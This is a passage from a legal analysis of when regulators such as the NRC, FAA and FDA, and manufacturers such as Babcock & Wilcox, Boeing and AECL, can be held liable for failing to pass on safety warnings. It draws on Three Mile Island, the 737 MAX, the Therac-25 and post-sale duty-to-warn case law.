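| Complaint against the NRC | Did it have a choice? | Was it a policy judgment? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It investigated Davis-Besse poorly | Yes, no rule fixed how far it should go | Yes, about the use of staff and money | Barred |
| It did not report an abnormal occurrence | Yes, until it determined that the event was significant | Presumed | Barred |
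| It did not notify plants of a generic problem | Yes, while it was deciding whether the problem was generic | Presumed | Barred, unless it had already classified the problem as generic |
| It licensed the plant without a study of small leaks | Yes, if no rule required the study | Presumed | Barred |

The 1984 court's remark about having "an option to choose" no longer holds, because *Berkovitz* requires courts to examine first whether the agency had such an option. If the Act had required the NRC to send every report of a stuck relief valve to all plants with the same valve within 30 days, the agency might still have escaped liability for ignoring the instruction under the Third Circuit's reasoning, but the exception would not protect it under the present test.

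The owners' best argument today would be based on the regulation on generic problems. It gave the NRC's enforcement office the job of notifying licensees, and unlike the Act, it did not expressly make the duty depend on what the Commission "determines". An NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that crews were likely to repeat the Davis-Besse mistake. The owners could argue that the agency had then identified a generic problem and had to notify licensees. But a court might not treat one official's observation as the agency's finding. The regulation also set no deadline and did not specify the content of the notice, so the government could argue that the licensee event report was sufficient notice.

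The owners might also try to revive *Griffin*, since *Berkovitz* left open whether the exception covers the application of objective scientific standards. The vaccine rules came close to such a standard. One required laboratory staff to inject monkeys with the vaccine and check that a specified number survived. Congress gave the NRC no standard that definite. The agency can determine as a matter of fact whether a valve stuck, but its decision about whether the event was "significant" for public safety depends partly on how much risk it thinks the public should bear.

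The fallback argument, that perhaps nobody at the NRC had decided anything, would be weaker now than in 1982. The government would only have to show that policy could justify not sending a Bulletin, the NRC's most urgent notice. It could say, for instance, that plants would take Bulletins less seriously if they received too many. It would not have to show that anyone at the NRC had thought of this. This rule has a practical justification, because otherwise almost any plaintiff could allege neglect and force officials to disprove it. But it can give an agency that neglected to read a report the same immunity as one that studied the report and decided against a warning.

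### Instructions and mistakes that defeat the exception

An operator has its best chance if it can identify an instruction that left the agency's staff no choice. A duty to act on a finding becomes such an instruction once the agency makes the finding. The exception would therefore probably not protect the NRC if it omitted a declared abnormal occurrence from its report to Congress.

Staff can also make careless mistakes unrelated to policy. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines Inc* (1967), the Second Circuit held the government liable because an air traffic controller's mistake kept information from a crew. On the evening of 30 November 1962, an Eastern Air Lines DC-7B was approaching Idlewild Airport in New York, now Kennedy, in fog. At 9:32:49 a coordinator loudly announced to the controllers that visibility had fallen from one mile to three-quarters of a mile. More than a minute later, the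 controller handling the flight told its crew that visibility was still one mile. The crew received no further weather information before the aircraft crashed about 12 minutes later, killing 25 people.

The crew had also flown the aircraft out of line with the runway and incorrectly carried out the procedure for abandoning the landing. The court held that negligence by both the airline and the government had caused the accident.

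The FAA's manual required controllers to report current weather "and subsequent changes, as necessary". The government argued that controllers had to report a change only when visibility fell below the aircraft's landing minimum of half a mile. The Second Circuit read the words more broadly, reasoning that a crew deciding whether to land would want to know about a 25% drop in visibility to a level close to the minimum. Two other controllers on duty had thought the drop important enough to report to their own flights.

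The government also relied on the discretionary function exception. The court replied that setting up an air traffic control system was a policy decision, but controllers had no discretion over whether to follow the manual. It also rejected the misrepresentation defence, because the real complaint was that the controller had done an operational task badly. Otherwise, it said, the government would be immune from liability for any operational failure that involved communication.

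Troutman had cited *Ingham* in the owners' favour, to show that a court could enforce a duty worded as loosely as "necessary". But the manual in *Ingham* did not make the duty depend on what the controller determined to be necessary, so the court could decide that for itself. The Energy Reorganization Act, the nuclear statute, gave that decision to the Commission. Anyone who drafts a duty to pass on warnings, whether for a nuclear, aviation or AI regulator, has to settle who decides whether the duty has arisen.

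The controller also had a much simpler task than the NRC. He had to read one number to a crew who needed it within minutes, and it is hard to think of a policy reason for giving them the old one. *Ingham* relied partly on a distinction between planning a service and carrying it out, which *Gaubert* has since weakened, but the result would probably be the same today because the controller was not making a policy judgment.

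In *Berkovitz*, the U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line using a 1955 case about a lighthouse. The Coast Guard could decide whether to operate the lighthouse, but the exception did not excuse its failure to keep the light working. Similarly, if the NRC decides to warn every plant with a certain valve and a clerk accidentally leaves one plant off the mailing list, the omission involves no policy judgment. If an engineer leaves the plant off because he thinks its risk is too low to justify a warning, the exception probably applies, even if he is wrong.

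### Asking a court to order the agency to act

The Third Circuit's footnote distinguished a damages suit from direct review, which usually takes place under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a federal court to set the decision aside or to order action the agency has unlawfully withheld, but it does not provide damages. Two Supreme Court decisions limit the Act's use against an agency that stays silent.

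In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, largely because the agency has to decide where to spend its resources. The presumption does not hold if Congress has given the agency guidelines for enforcing it.

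*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned a complaint that the Bureau of Land Management was failing to protect land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only if the law requires it to take a specific, discrete action. If the law requires a decision but leaves its content to the agency, a court can order the agency to decide but cannot tell it what to decide.

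An operator that wanted the NRC to issue a Bulletin would therefore have a weak case, unless it could find a rule that required one. It would have a stronger case if the NRC had formally decided that an event was not an abnormal occurrence, because the 1974 Act expressly preserves review of that determination. Even then, winning might only lead the NRC to reach the same conclusion with better reasons. A request for an order would be strongest after an agency had made a finding that triggered a mandatory duty, such as the FDA's duty to order a company to stop distributing a dangerous device.

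The usefulness of direct review also depends on when an operator learns of a danger. Review can help an operator that has heard of a fault and wants the regulator to do more about it, but it does little for one that does not yet know the danger exists. The report that Three Mile Island's owners received in 1978 contained nothing that would have led them to ask a judge for the NRC's views on how crews behave.

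### The DC-10 door and the FDA's hidden summaries

Regulators can also decide how strong a warning to give, or where to keep the information they receive. These decisions have had serious consequences in aviation and medical devices.

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure made part of the cabin floor collapse onto the control cables, but the crew landed in Detroit and nobody died. FAA staff prepared to issue an airworthiness directive, but the head of the agency agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that the company would deal with the problem through service bulletins, which recommend changes to airlines but do not bind them. On 3 March 1974, the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened soon after take-off from Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

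The airlines received the bulletins, so the fault was not secret, but the FAA withheld a directive legally requiring them to correct it. A directive would have made the repair compulsory and shown every airline that the regulator considered the door unsafe. It might not have saved the Turkish aircraft, because the manufacturer's records wrongly showed that its workers had already fitted one of the modifications to that door.

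A damages suit over the FAA's choice would face a serious obstacle because, under *Varig*, how an agency enforces safety rules is a matter of policy. A plaintiff would have a better argument if the FAA had already made the finding that a directive requires. If the agency reached an informal agreement with the manufacturer, its files are less likely to contain that finding.

The FDA's alternative summary reports involved far more incidents. From the late 1990s, the agency allowed some manufacturers to send it periodic summaries of certain well-known device problems instead of individual reports. These summaries did not appear in the public database that hospitals and doctors could search. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported more than a million incidents this way since 2016, including many involving surgical staplers. The FDA ended the programme and published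 the past data that June.

The agency had an understandable reason to accept summaries, because reading thousands of similar reports about a familiar problem takes staff away from new problems. But that reason does not explain why it left the summaries out of the public database. A surgeon who searched there for a stapler's record would have found only part of it and could have concluded that the device was safer than it was. The quarterly malfunction summaries that the FDA has accepted since 2018 come under a separate scheme and do go into the database.

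A hospital that sued the FDA over the hidden reports would have to show that a rule required the agency to put them in the database. Otherwise the agency could describe the reports' format and storage location as choices about how to use its resources, and under *Gaubert* a court would presume that the agency had made them for that reason. The hospital could rely on *Berkovitz* only if the FDA had adopted a firm policy of publishing every report and its staff had then ignored it.

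### English law

English law has no general statutory exception for discretionary decisions. An English court first considers whether the regulator owed the claimant a duty of care, which can depend on whom the safety rules are meant to protect.

In *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), an aircraft owner claimed that the British aviation regulator had been negligent in certifying his aircraft as fit to fly. The Court of Appeal held that the regulator owed him no duty of care, because its job was to protect the public from owners who failed to maintain their aircraft, and he remained responsible for his own. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the same court allowed a claim by a passenger injured in a light aircraft built from a kit. It held that the inspector who had approved the aircraft, and the association he acted for, owed the passenger a duty of care.

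The NRC's first defence in the Three Mile Island litigation was that its rules protected the public and not the industry, which is much like the reasoning in *Philcox*. Troutman rejected this defence because of what Congress had intended for utilities, but an English court might well accept it if a plant's owner sued. An injured member of the public would be closer to the passenger in *Perrett*.

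Neither English case concerned a regulator that had kept one operator's report from another. English courts are generally reluctant to hold a public body liable for failing to prevent harm caused by someone else, unless the body made the danger worse or took on a responsibility to the claimant. A regulator that only receives incident reports has probably not taken on such a responsibility. If it promises to alert airlines or utilities to faults in their type of equipment, they have a much better argument that it has, especially if they stop looking for those faults themselves.

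## Judging whether a manufacturer must warn its other customers

In much of the United States, a manufacturer must warn users of a danger it learns of after the sale. This post-sale duty to warn comes mainly from state court decisions in injury cases, so it varies by state. A manufacturer that keeps quiet about a fault does not have the immunity that usually protects a regulator. However, courts normally enforce the duty by awarding damages after somebody has been hurt, so an operator can rarely use it to obtain a report in advance.

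### Buick brakes and aircraft engines

*Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Ross, 2019) dates the American duty from 1959, when the Michigan Supreme Court decided a case about the 1953 Buick, whose power brakes could fail without notice. A sealing ring hardened and let the brake fluid escape, and the driver could then push the pedal to the floor without slowing the car.

Buick, a division of General Motors, sent its dealers a technical bulletin in November 1953 and supplied them with nearly 8,000 free repair kits by the end of the year. Dealers were to repair any 1953 Buick that came into the workshop, even if the owner had not complained, and they did not tell the owners why. One dealer's assistant service manager testified that Buick would not let him write to owners and called it "a hush thing." Buick's general service manager said that contacting owners was the dealers' job, and that Buick did not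 know who all the owners were.

In *Comstock v. General Motors Corp*, Justice Edwards (1959) held that once General Motors discovered a hidden defect in its brakes, it had to take all reasonable means to warn the people who had bought the cars. Warning the dealers was not enough. In January 1954 a customer had brought in a Buick whose brakes had failed the day before. The assistant service manager forgot about the brakes, tried to move the car, and crushed the leg of a mechanic, Robert Comstock, who lost the leg. The trial judge thought this carelessness relieved General Motors of responsibility, but Edwards disagreed. A prompt warning would probably have led the customer to repair the brakes before they failed.

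The duty soon extended to aviation. A Braniff Airways DC-7C crashed near Miami in March 1958 after a cylinder broke away from one of its engines. Curtiss-Wright, which made the engine, had known of similar separations for nearly eight months. In *Braniff Airways, Inc. v. Curtiss-Wright Corporation* (1969), Judge Hays held that a jury should decide whether the company had been negligent. A manufacturer that learns of a dangerous design defect must fix it or, if it cannot do so completely, at least give users adequate warnings and instructions for reducing the danger.

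Curtiss-Wright had sold the engine to Douglas Aircraft, which installed it in an airliner and sold the airliner to Braniff. Braniff later moved the engine to the aircraft that crashed. The court said the duty was owed to "users", so an engine maker could not avoid it merely because it had no contract with the airline.

### The four conditions

Neither decision explained when a warning is worth sending. A company may have sold thousands of products over several decades and may learn something new about them every week. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes the law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". Henderson and Twerski were the main drafters of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1998. A Restatement summarises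 the law and proposes rules, but it binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it.

Section 10 makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable person in its position would have sent a warning. That is so when:

1. The seller is aware, or ought to be, of a serious danger that the product will injure people or damage property.
2. The seller can identify those who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk.
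3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and those who receive it can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A plaintiff must prove all four. Section 10 applies even if the product was not defective when the company sold it, which makes it broader than the rule in several states.

Before Minnesota adopted section 10 in 2018, courts applying its law weighed five factors from a 1988 case about exploding truck-tyre rims. One factor was whether the manufacturer had already issued a warning voluntarily. Justice Chutich (2018), in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc*, objected that this could lead a company to say nothing in the hope that a court would find no duty. Section 10 omits that factor, so a company does not increase its legal exposure by sharing a report early.

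### States that reject or narrow the duty

Illinois courts impose no general duty to warn of a defect first discovered after the sale. The state's Supreme Court kept to this rule in *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011). In that case, a 1993 Lincoln Town Car caught fire after an object in the boot punctured the fuel tank. Ford had learned of similar punctures in police cars built on the same platform. About a decade after it sold the Lincoln, it developed a protective boot liner and packing advice for the police cars, and it notified police fleets but not civilian owners.

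The plaintiffs argued that a company that warns some of its customers must warn the others. The court replied that Ford had undertaken only to make police work safer, so it had taken on no duty to civilians. In Illinois, a manufacturer that knew or should have known of a hazard at the time of sale has a continuing duty to warn, but the case had not gone to the jury on that basis. The court left open whether it would adopt section 10. For now, an Illinois manufacturer can sometimes lawfully share a safety lesson with one group of users and not another.

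In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer has a duty to warn customers after a sale only if the product was defective when sold. In *DeSantis v. Frick Co.* (1999), a worker died after a valve on an industrial freezer from 1964 ruptured and released ammonia. The manufacturer had not told its customers about devices, developed decades later, that would have made the rupture less likely. Judge Lally-Green refused to adopt section 10, partly because it would remove the need to prove that the product was defective when it left the seller. She also thought that a test of reasonableness had no place in Pennsylvania's strict liability law, which does not depend on carelessness. The state's Supreme Court relaxed the separation between strict liability and negligence in 2014, so her second reason is weaker today.

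But Pennsylvania enforces the duty when the product was defective from the start. Lally-Green described an earlier case, *Walton v. Avco Corp.* (1992), in which the engine maker Avco discovered a defective oil pump and sent repair instructions to Hughes, the helicopter's manufacturer. Hughes did not forward them to the owner or to authorised service centres. A year later a workshop overhauled the engine without repairing the pump, and a pilot and passenger later died. The state's Supreme Court held that Hughes should have passed on the warning even though another company had made the engine. A federal court has since limited this duty in a case about a snow thrower, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Federal District Court Recognizes Important Limitations on Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, but snow throwers are much harder to trace than helicopters or reactors.

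Other states draw the line elsewhere:

- Michigan has narrowed *Comstock*. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), its Supreme Court confined the duty to hidden defects that existed at manufacture and refused to add a duty to recall. Earlier complaints can still matter. In January 2026, in a case about an electric bicycle whose front forks buckled, the state's Court of Appeals found a triable question over whether the seller had taken reasonable care to warn after other customers reported damaged forks (State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026)).
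- New Jersey's product liability statute covers dangers that the manufacturer discovers, or should discover, after the sale, as Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains.
- Massachusetts recognises a continuing duty but does not extend it to "remote" second-hand purchasers, according to the law firm Johnson & Bell.
- Ohio's Supreme Court has interpreted its statute narrowly. Porter Wright's *Ohio Supreme Court considers manufacturers' postmarket duty to warn consumers* describes a dissenting judge's complaint that the majority had treated what Ford knew before the sale as irrelevant to a claim about warnings after it. Illinois comes close to the opposite rule.
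- Tennessee does not recognise the duty, according to two cases mentioned in Day on Torts' *Post-Sale Duties*.

In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), which is unrelated to the helicopter case, an English court reached much the same result as *Comstock*. British Leyland knew that wheels had come off some Austin Allegros, and it told its dealers but not the cars' owners. The judge held that the company should have been open about the problem.

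### Babcock & Wilcox after September 1977

Section 10 did not exist in 1977, and no court decided whether Babcock & Wilcox should have warned its other customers about Davis-Besse. On the evidence now available, the company's situation probably met all four conditions for a duty to warn.

The company's knowledge came from Joseph Kelly, the engineer who wrote the memo of 1 November 1977. The *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979) of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) records his July 1979 testimony. The company sent him to Davis-Besse for two days, and when he returned he explained the sequence of events to about thirty colleagues. Afterwards Bert Dunn, who managed the emergency cooling unit, told him that stopping the pumps under different circumstances could have damaged the core. Dunn wrote the February 1978 warning that the Kemeny Commission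 thought could have prevented the accident.

Babcock & Wilcox would have had one serious defense. After another event at Davis-Besse on 23 October involving the same emergency pumps, Kelly asked the company's simulator instructors how they taught crews to use them. They assured him that crews learned to check the pressurizer level, the pressure and the temperature before stopping the pumps, and none of them could explain why the Davis-Besse crew had acted differently. If the company relied on this assurance, it might reasonably have blamed that one crew.

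Within ten days of Kelly's memo, his colleague Walters replied that the crew had done what the company trained it to do. The two accounts could not both be right. The company therefore had a reason to find out what its customers' crews believed, and under section 10 it is enough that a seller "should know" of a risk. Kelly sent his memo to seven people, but none gave him their views and he did not follow up.

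Babcock & Wilcox could easily have found its other customers, because it had supplied reactors to only a small number of utilities and had a department to deal with them. Whether those utilities were "unaware" is less clear, because the owners of Three Mile Island had received a 1978 licensee event report about Davis-Besse. A manufacturer need not warn people of what they already know. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a claim that Raytheon had failed to tell an aircraft's buyer about an FAA statement on its wiring, because the pilot already knew about it. But the Davis-Besse report dealt only with faulty equipment, so the owners knew of the event but not of the most important risk.

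Babcock & Wilcox also had useful guidance to send. Kelly's memo proposed guidelines for crews, which he wanted the company to send out if its existing instructions proved inadequate. A letter might have made a difference even though Three Mile Island handled reports from other plants slowly. More than a year remained before the accident, and an instruction from the reactor's designer to change an emergency procedure would have been harder to overlook than a summary of another plant's repairs. Writing to a few utilities would have cost very little compared with the possible damage to a core.

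Pennsylvania law would have led to the same result for a different reason. The plant's owners would have needed to show that the reactor was defective when Babcock & Wilcox sold it. Pennsylvania courts accept that inadequate instructions can make a product defective, and the company had taught its rule about the pressurizer before Three Mile Island's second unit opened.

Recovering the money might have been harder than proving the duty to warn. In a 1986 maritime case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has no duty in tort to prevent a product from damaging only itself. The buyer must rely on its contract, which may cap what the manufacturer owes. Many states have a similar rule. *Products Liability in Maritime Law* (Lavalley, 2008) discusses a court that refused to hold a manufacturer liable for failing to warn of post-sale defects when the loss was purely economic. An airline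 or utility that loses only its own equipment and income may therefore have a weaker claim than an injured passenger or neighbour.

### The NRC's penalty

The NRC acted against Babcock & Wilcox on 10 April 1980 under Part 21, the rule on defects in nuclear parts and services. The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) listed four matters that the company had known about but had not put through the procedures it needed for evaluating possible defects:

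- the lack of sufficient instructions about the emergency pumps, which an engineer's memo had raised in November 1977;
- a missing analysis of certain small leaks at Davis-Besse, which senior engineers had known about since November 1978;
- a missing analysis of small leaks while the main coolant pumps were running, which affected Babcock & Wilcox plants generally and which senior engineers had also known about since November 1978;
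- the Tennessee Valley Authority's report on small leaks, which the company had received in May 1978.

The two missing analyses appear to be the ones that Lucius Cartin had suggested keeping from the NRC and Toledo Edison.

The NRC classified the lack of adequate instructions as a "defect". Under its reading of Part 21, a gap in a manufacturer's training is no less reportable than a broken part.

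The NRC counted each day from 4 December 1978 to 28 March 1979 as a separate violation. At $5,000 a day, the 115 days came to $575,000, but the law then limited penalties to $25,000 in any 30-day period, so the NRC proposed $100,000. It gave the company 20 days to admit or deny the violations. The penalty was for failing to evaluate and report, and for having inadequate procedures. It did not cover failing to write to other utilities, because Part 21 did not make that a general duty.

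### The owners' suit and its settlement

The owners sued Babcock & Wilcox for about $4 billion. The two sides announced a settlement on 24 January 1983, after the owners had presented their whole case at trial. An NRC team reviewed the trial record, about 7,400 pages of testimony and 478 exhibits, and found nothing that significantly changed the agency's understanding of the accident.

Some of the evidence conflicted. For example, the owners argued that the crew had fully restored emergency cooling at about 5:41 a.m., but earlier investigations had concluded that the crew did not fully restore the flow then. The owners based their chronology on interviews with the crew and supported it at trial with an engineering analysis and an expert witness. Witnesses also disagreed about whether earlier incidents had influenced the crew. The NRC team found no sign that anyone had lied in the conflicts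 it examined, but it warned that the trial was meant to assign blame and gave an incomplete picture of the accident.

Babcock & Wilcox agreed to give the owners rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services over ten years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983). That is less than 1% of what the owners had claimed, and they would receive it only if they kept buying from the company. The owners said they would use the money to clean up the reactor.

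A settlement is an agreement between the parties, so it does not establish that Babcock & Wilcox had a duty to warn, that it broke the duty, or that a warning would have prevented the accident. Another utility could not cite it as precedent. Nor could another manufacturer cite the small sum as proof that the claim was weak, because the sum might reflect the contract's limits on liability, the crew's mistakes, the cost of a trial, or each side's need to keep doing business with the other. Even a verdict for the owners would not have bound other courts. Setting a precedent would have required an appeal, which the settlement made unnecessary.

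### The 737 MAX

Boeing could not have claimed it was unable to find its customers, because airlines deal with an aircraft's manufacturer for decades. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

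A cockpit warning called "AOA Disagree" was supposed to appear when the two sensors gave different readings. Within months of the first deliveries, Boeing's engineers discovered that the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing concluded that this did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later software update. It told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the first crash. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the warning did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

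The committee also found that Boeing had seen signs of danger in MCAS itself. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds. It also persuaded the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

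On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the electric trim motor that moved the nose and landed safely. Their report to the airline's engineers left out important details, including how they had regained control. The next day, the same aircraft took off with a different crew, had the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

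Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November about the effects of a false sensor reading, and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. Both gave pilots a procedure, but neither named MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public first saw that estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading activated MCAS, killing 157 people.

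Under section 10, the failed warning display and MCAS raise different questions. Boeing could say it honestly judged the display unimportant. A court would ask whether a reasonable manufacturer would have agreed, given that airlines had paid for aircraft with a working warning and Boeing could have told them by letter. The case for a duty to explain MCAS is much stronger after the first crash, when Boeing knew that the system could overpower a crew. Boeing did send a warning then, so the dispute would be over whether it was adequate. The airlines received instructions but not the FAA's estimate, and the estimate might have led some to ground their aircraft.

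The court cases did not resolve these questions. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements unit about how MCAS worked. In return for a deferred prosecution, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $500 million to the victims' families and $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, more than $2.5 billion in total. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022, and the department did not charge the other.

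In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected that deal. The two sides then made another, worth $1.1 billion, under which the government dropped the charge. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, and some of the families appealed.

Most of the families settled their civil suits. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian Airlines cases, so juries had to decide only the amount, not what Boeing should have told airlines or when. The first such verdict, in November 2025, awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger.

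### The Therac-25 and the hospital as customer

The Therac-25 treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed only eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993.

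After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, and the company told him this was impossible. A patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose the next month. AECL suspected a switch, modified the machines and told users to check one part by eye. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused a patient's injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

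In March 1986 the Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, gave a patient a fatal overdose. AECL's engineers told the hospital that they knew of no overdoses by a Therac-25. The hospital tested the machine, found nothing wrong and put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later it gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the technician who had operated the machine then worked out how to reproduce the fault, which occurred when an experienced technician corrected the treatment settings very quickly.

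The engineers who gave these assurances may not have known about the earlier accidents. Their ignorance would not have helped AECL much under section 10, because a company should know what its own customers have reported to it. AECL had so few machines in use that it could have telephoned every hospital in an afternoon. Its first letter after the Tyler accidents told users to disable the key for correcting settings but did not describe the defect or the danger, and the FDA found it inadequate. Hospital physicists formed a users' group to exchange information themselves. The injured patients' suits were settled, so no court decided whether AECL should have told one hospital about another's accident.

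In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn a hospital about the risks of a device, as well as the people who use it there. A surgeon had used Intuitive's da Vinci robot to remove the prostate of Fred Taylor, who was much heavier than the patients the company recommended for new users. It was the surgeon's first such operation without a supervisor. Taylor suffered serious complications and died four years later.

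Intuitive argued that it had warned the surgeon. American courts generally accept that a manufacturer of drugs or medical devices can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who decides on the treatment. The Washington court held that Intuitive also had a separate duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it and with what training. Because the trial judge had not told the jury about this duty, the court ordered a new trial.

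*Taylor* was about warnings that should have accompanied the product. But Washington's product liability statute also requires a manufacturer to act prudently when it learns of a danger later, and a hospital needs to know about a new danger for the same reasons. The hospital can withdraw a machine, retrain its staff or check other patients, while a single surgeon may only be able to change his own practice. Courts elsewhere may give more weight to the warning to the doctor, because *Taylor* relied on the wording of Washington's statute.

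### Operators that never bought from the company

The duty to warn often extends to operators who never dealt with the manufacturer because they bought its product from someone else, so "customer" can be a misleading word here. Braniff bought its engine through Douglas. The owner in *Walton v. Avco* depended on a notice that reached the helicopter's manufacturer but went no further.

The duty to warn is limited in practice by whether the manufacturer can find the other operator. In *Great Northern*, a McMillan Electric motor was suspected of starting a fire in a home ventilator. McMillan had sold its motors only to Nutech, the ventilator's manufacturer, and Nutech's ventilators had gone to about 18,000 American customers under Honeywell's name. McMillan knew of about ten other fires but had no records of who owned the ventilators. Chutich therefore held that McMillan had no post-sale duty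 to warn the owners. McMillan also knew that Nutech was aware of the fires and was warning people, at least in Canada.

That reasoning would not help a supplier of reactor parts, since anyone can find out which plants use a particular reactor. It might help the maker of a common electronic component, whose product may be in thousands of devices it has never heard of. Such a maker would be wise to warn the companies it sells to and ask them to pass the warning on.

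A company can also inherit users by taking over another firm's product line. Section 13 of the Restatement covers such companies if they have a continuing relationship with the earlier buyers, such as a repair contract. Yeary (2025), a lawyer who writes from the defence's point of view, describes an attempt to use Section 13 against CooperSurgical, which acquired a contraceptive device from Teva in 2017. Teva had made and sold the plaintiffs' devices before the transfer, but doctors found them broken afterwards. Under Section 13, the new company's duty to warn depends on its having some profitable connection with the old customers, so it would not have to warn everyone.

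The hardest case is an operator that uses a competitor's product with the same weakness. Section 10 covers harm from a product the company sold or distributed, and tort law generally does not require a company to protect strangers from a danger it did not create. A pump manufacturer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a common design therefore probably has no common-law duty to warn hospitals that bought a rival's pumps. It might acquire that duty by promising to warn them, or by licensing the design and continuing to control the instructions.

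California has made an exception for medicines. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), its Supreme Court held that the maker of a brand-name drug can be liable for an inadequate warning even to patients who took another company's generic copy. Federal law requires the generic's label to match the brand's, so the brand's maker in effect writes the warning for both. Most American courts have rejected this kind of liability. Even California's rule depends on one company's legal control over its competitors' warnings, which manufacturers of pumps or aircraft do not have.

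Operators have even less of a duty to warn one another. Toledo Edison did not design, sell or distribute the reactor at Three Mile Island, so section 10 would not have applied to it. It had not promised to warn that plant's owners and had done nothing to create the danger there. Unless a statute or contract required it to share what its crew had learned, it could lawfully have kept silent.

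## Enforcing the duty to report medical device failures

A manufacturer that fails to file a required medical device report breaks federal law, but in most of the United States only the federal government can take it to court for that. Some injured patients have sued over missing reports, and courts disagree about whether they can. The answer matters to other hospitals because a report that never reaches the FDA cannot appear in the public database they search.

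The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives private parties no right to enforce it, as the Justice Department told the Supreme Court in a brief in *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Kent*. States can enforce some of the Act's food rules, but not its medical device rules. Anyone who believes a manufacturer has defrauded the FDA may petition the agency, which can refuse to act. The FDA can withdraw a device's approval or seek civil penalties. The government can also ask a court to stop sales or seize devices, and can prosecute the company.

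### What the Supreme Court left for patients

A patient has to sue under state law instead, and federal law displaces, or preempts, some state claims. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 expressly forbid states to impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a heart catheter that burst, the Supreme Court applied this to devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The 8-to-1 decision bars claims over negligent design, testing, manufacturing and labelling to the extent that they would impose requirements beyond federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.

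Under *Riegel*, a state may still award damages to a patient, but only if the manufacturer broke a federal rule and state law imposes a matching duty, which courts call a parallel duty.

In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court had already limited such suits. Patients with bone screws in their spines sued a consultant that had helped the manufacturer get the screws approved, accusing it of lying to the FDA. The Court held that federal law implicitly barred the suit. The FDA has its own powers to punish fraud, and the patients' claims existed only because federal law required disclosure to the agency.

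Patients' claims must therefore fit through what courts call a "narrow gap". The conduct must violate a federal rule, but that violation cannot be the only basis for the claim.

For devices with premarket approval, patients cannot sue a manufacturer for failing to warn purchasers directly. FDA rules allow the manufacturer to send doctors new warnings but do not require it to, so a state duty to send them would be an additional requirement, which federal law bars. Patients have had to argue instead that failing to report to the FDA was itself a failure to warn. Most devices reach the market through a lighter review that compares them with an existing product, and patients can usually bring ordinary claims over those devices.

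### Hughes and Stengel

In October 2006 a device that treats heavy menstrual bleeding with hot salt water leaked and gave Jan Hughes second-degree burns. Its manufacturer, Boston Scientific, reported only some of the burns it caused. Under the company's own rule, for example, staff did not report a second-degree burn if ointment could treat it. In 2008 the FDA directed the company to drop the rule. Between 2002 and Hughes's injury, the company had filed 62 reports, including 53 about leaks or burns. From the change in 2008 to July 2009, it filed 495, including 247 about leaks or burns.

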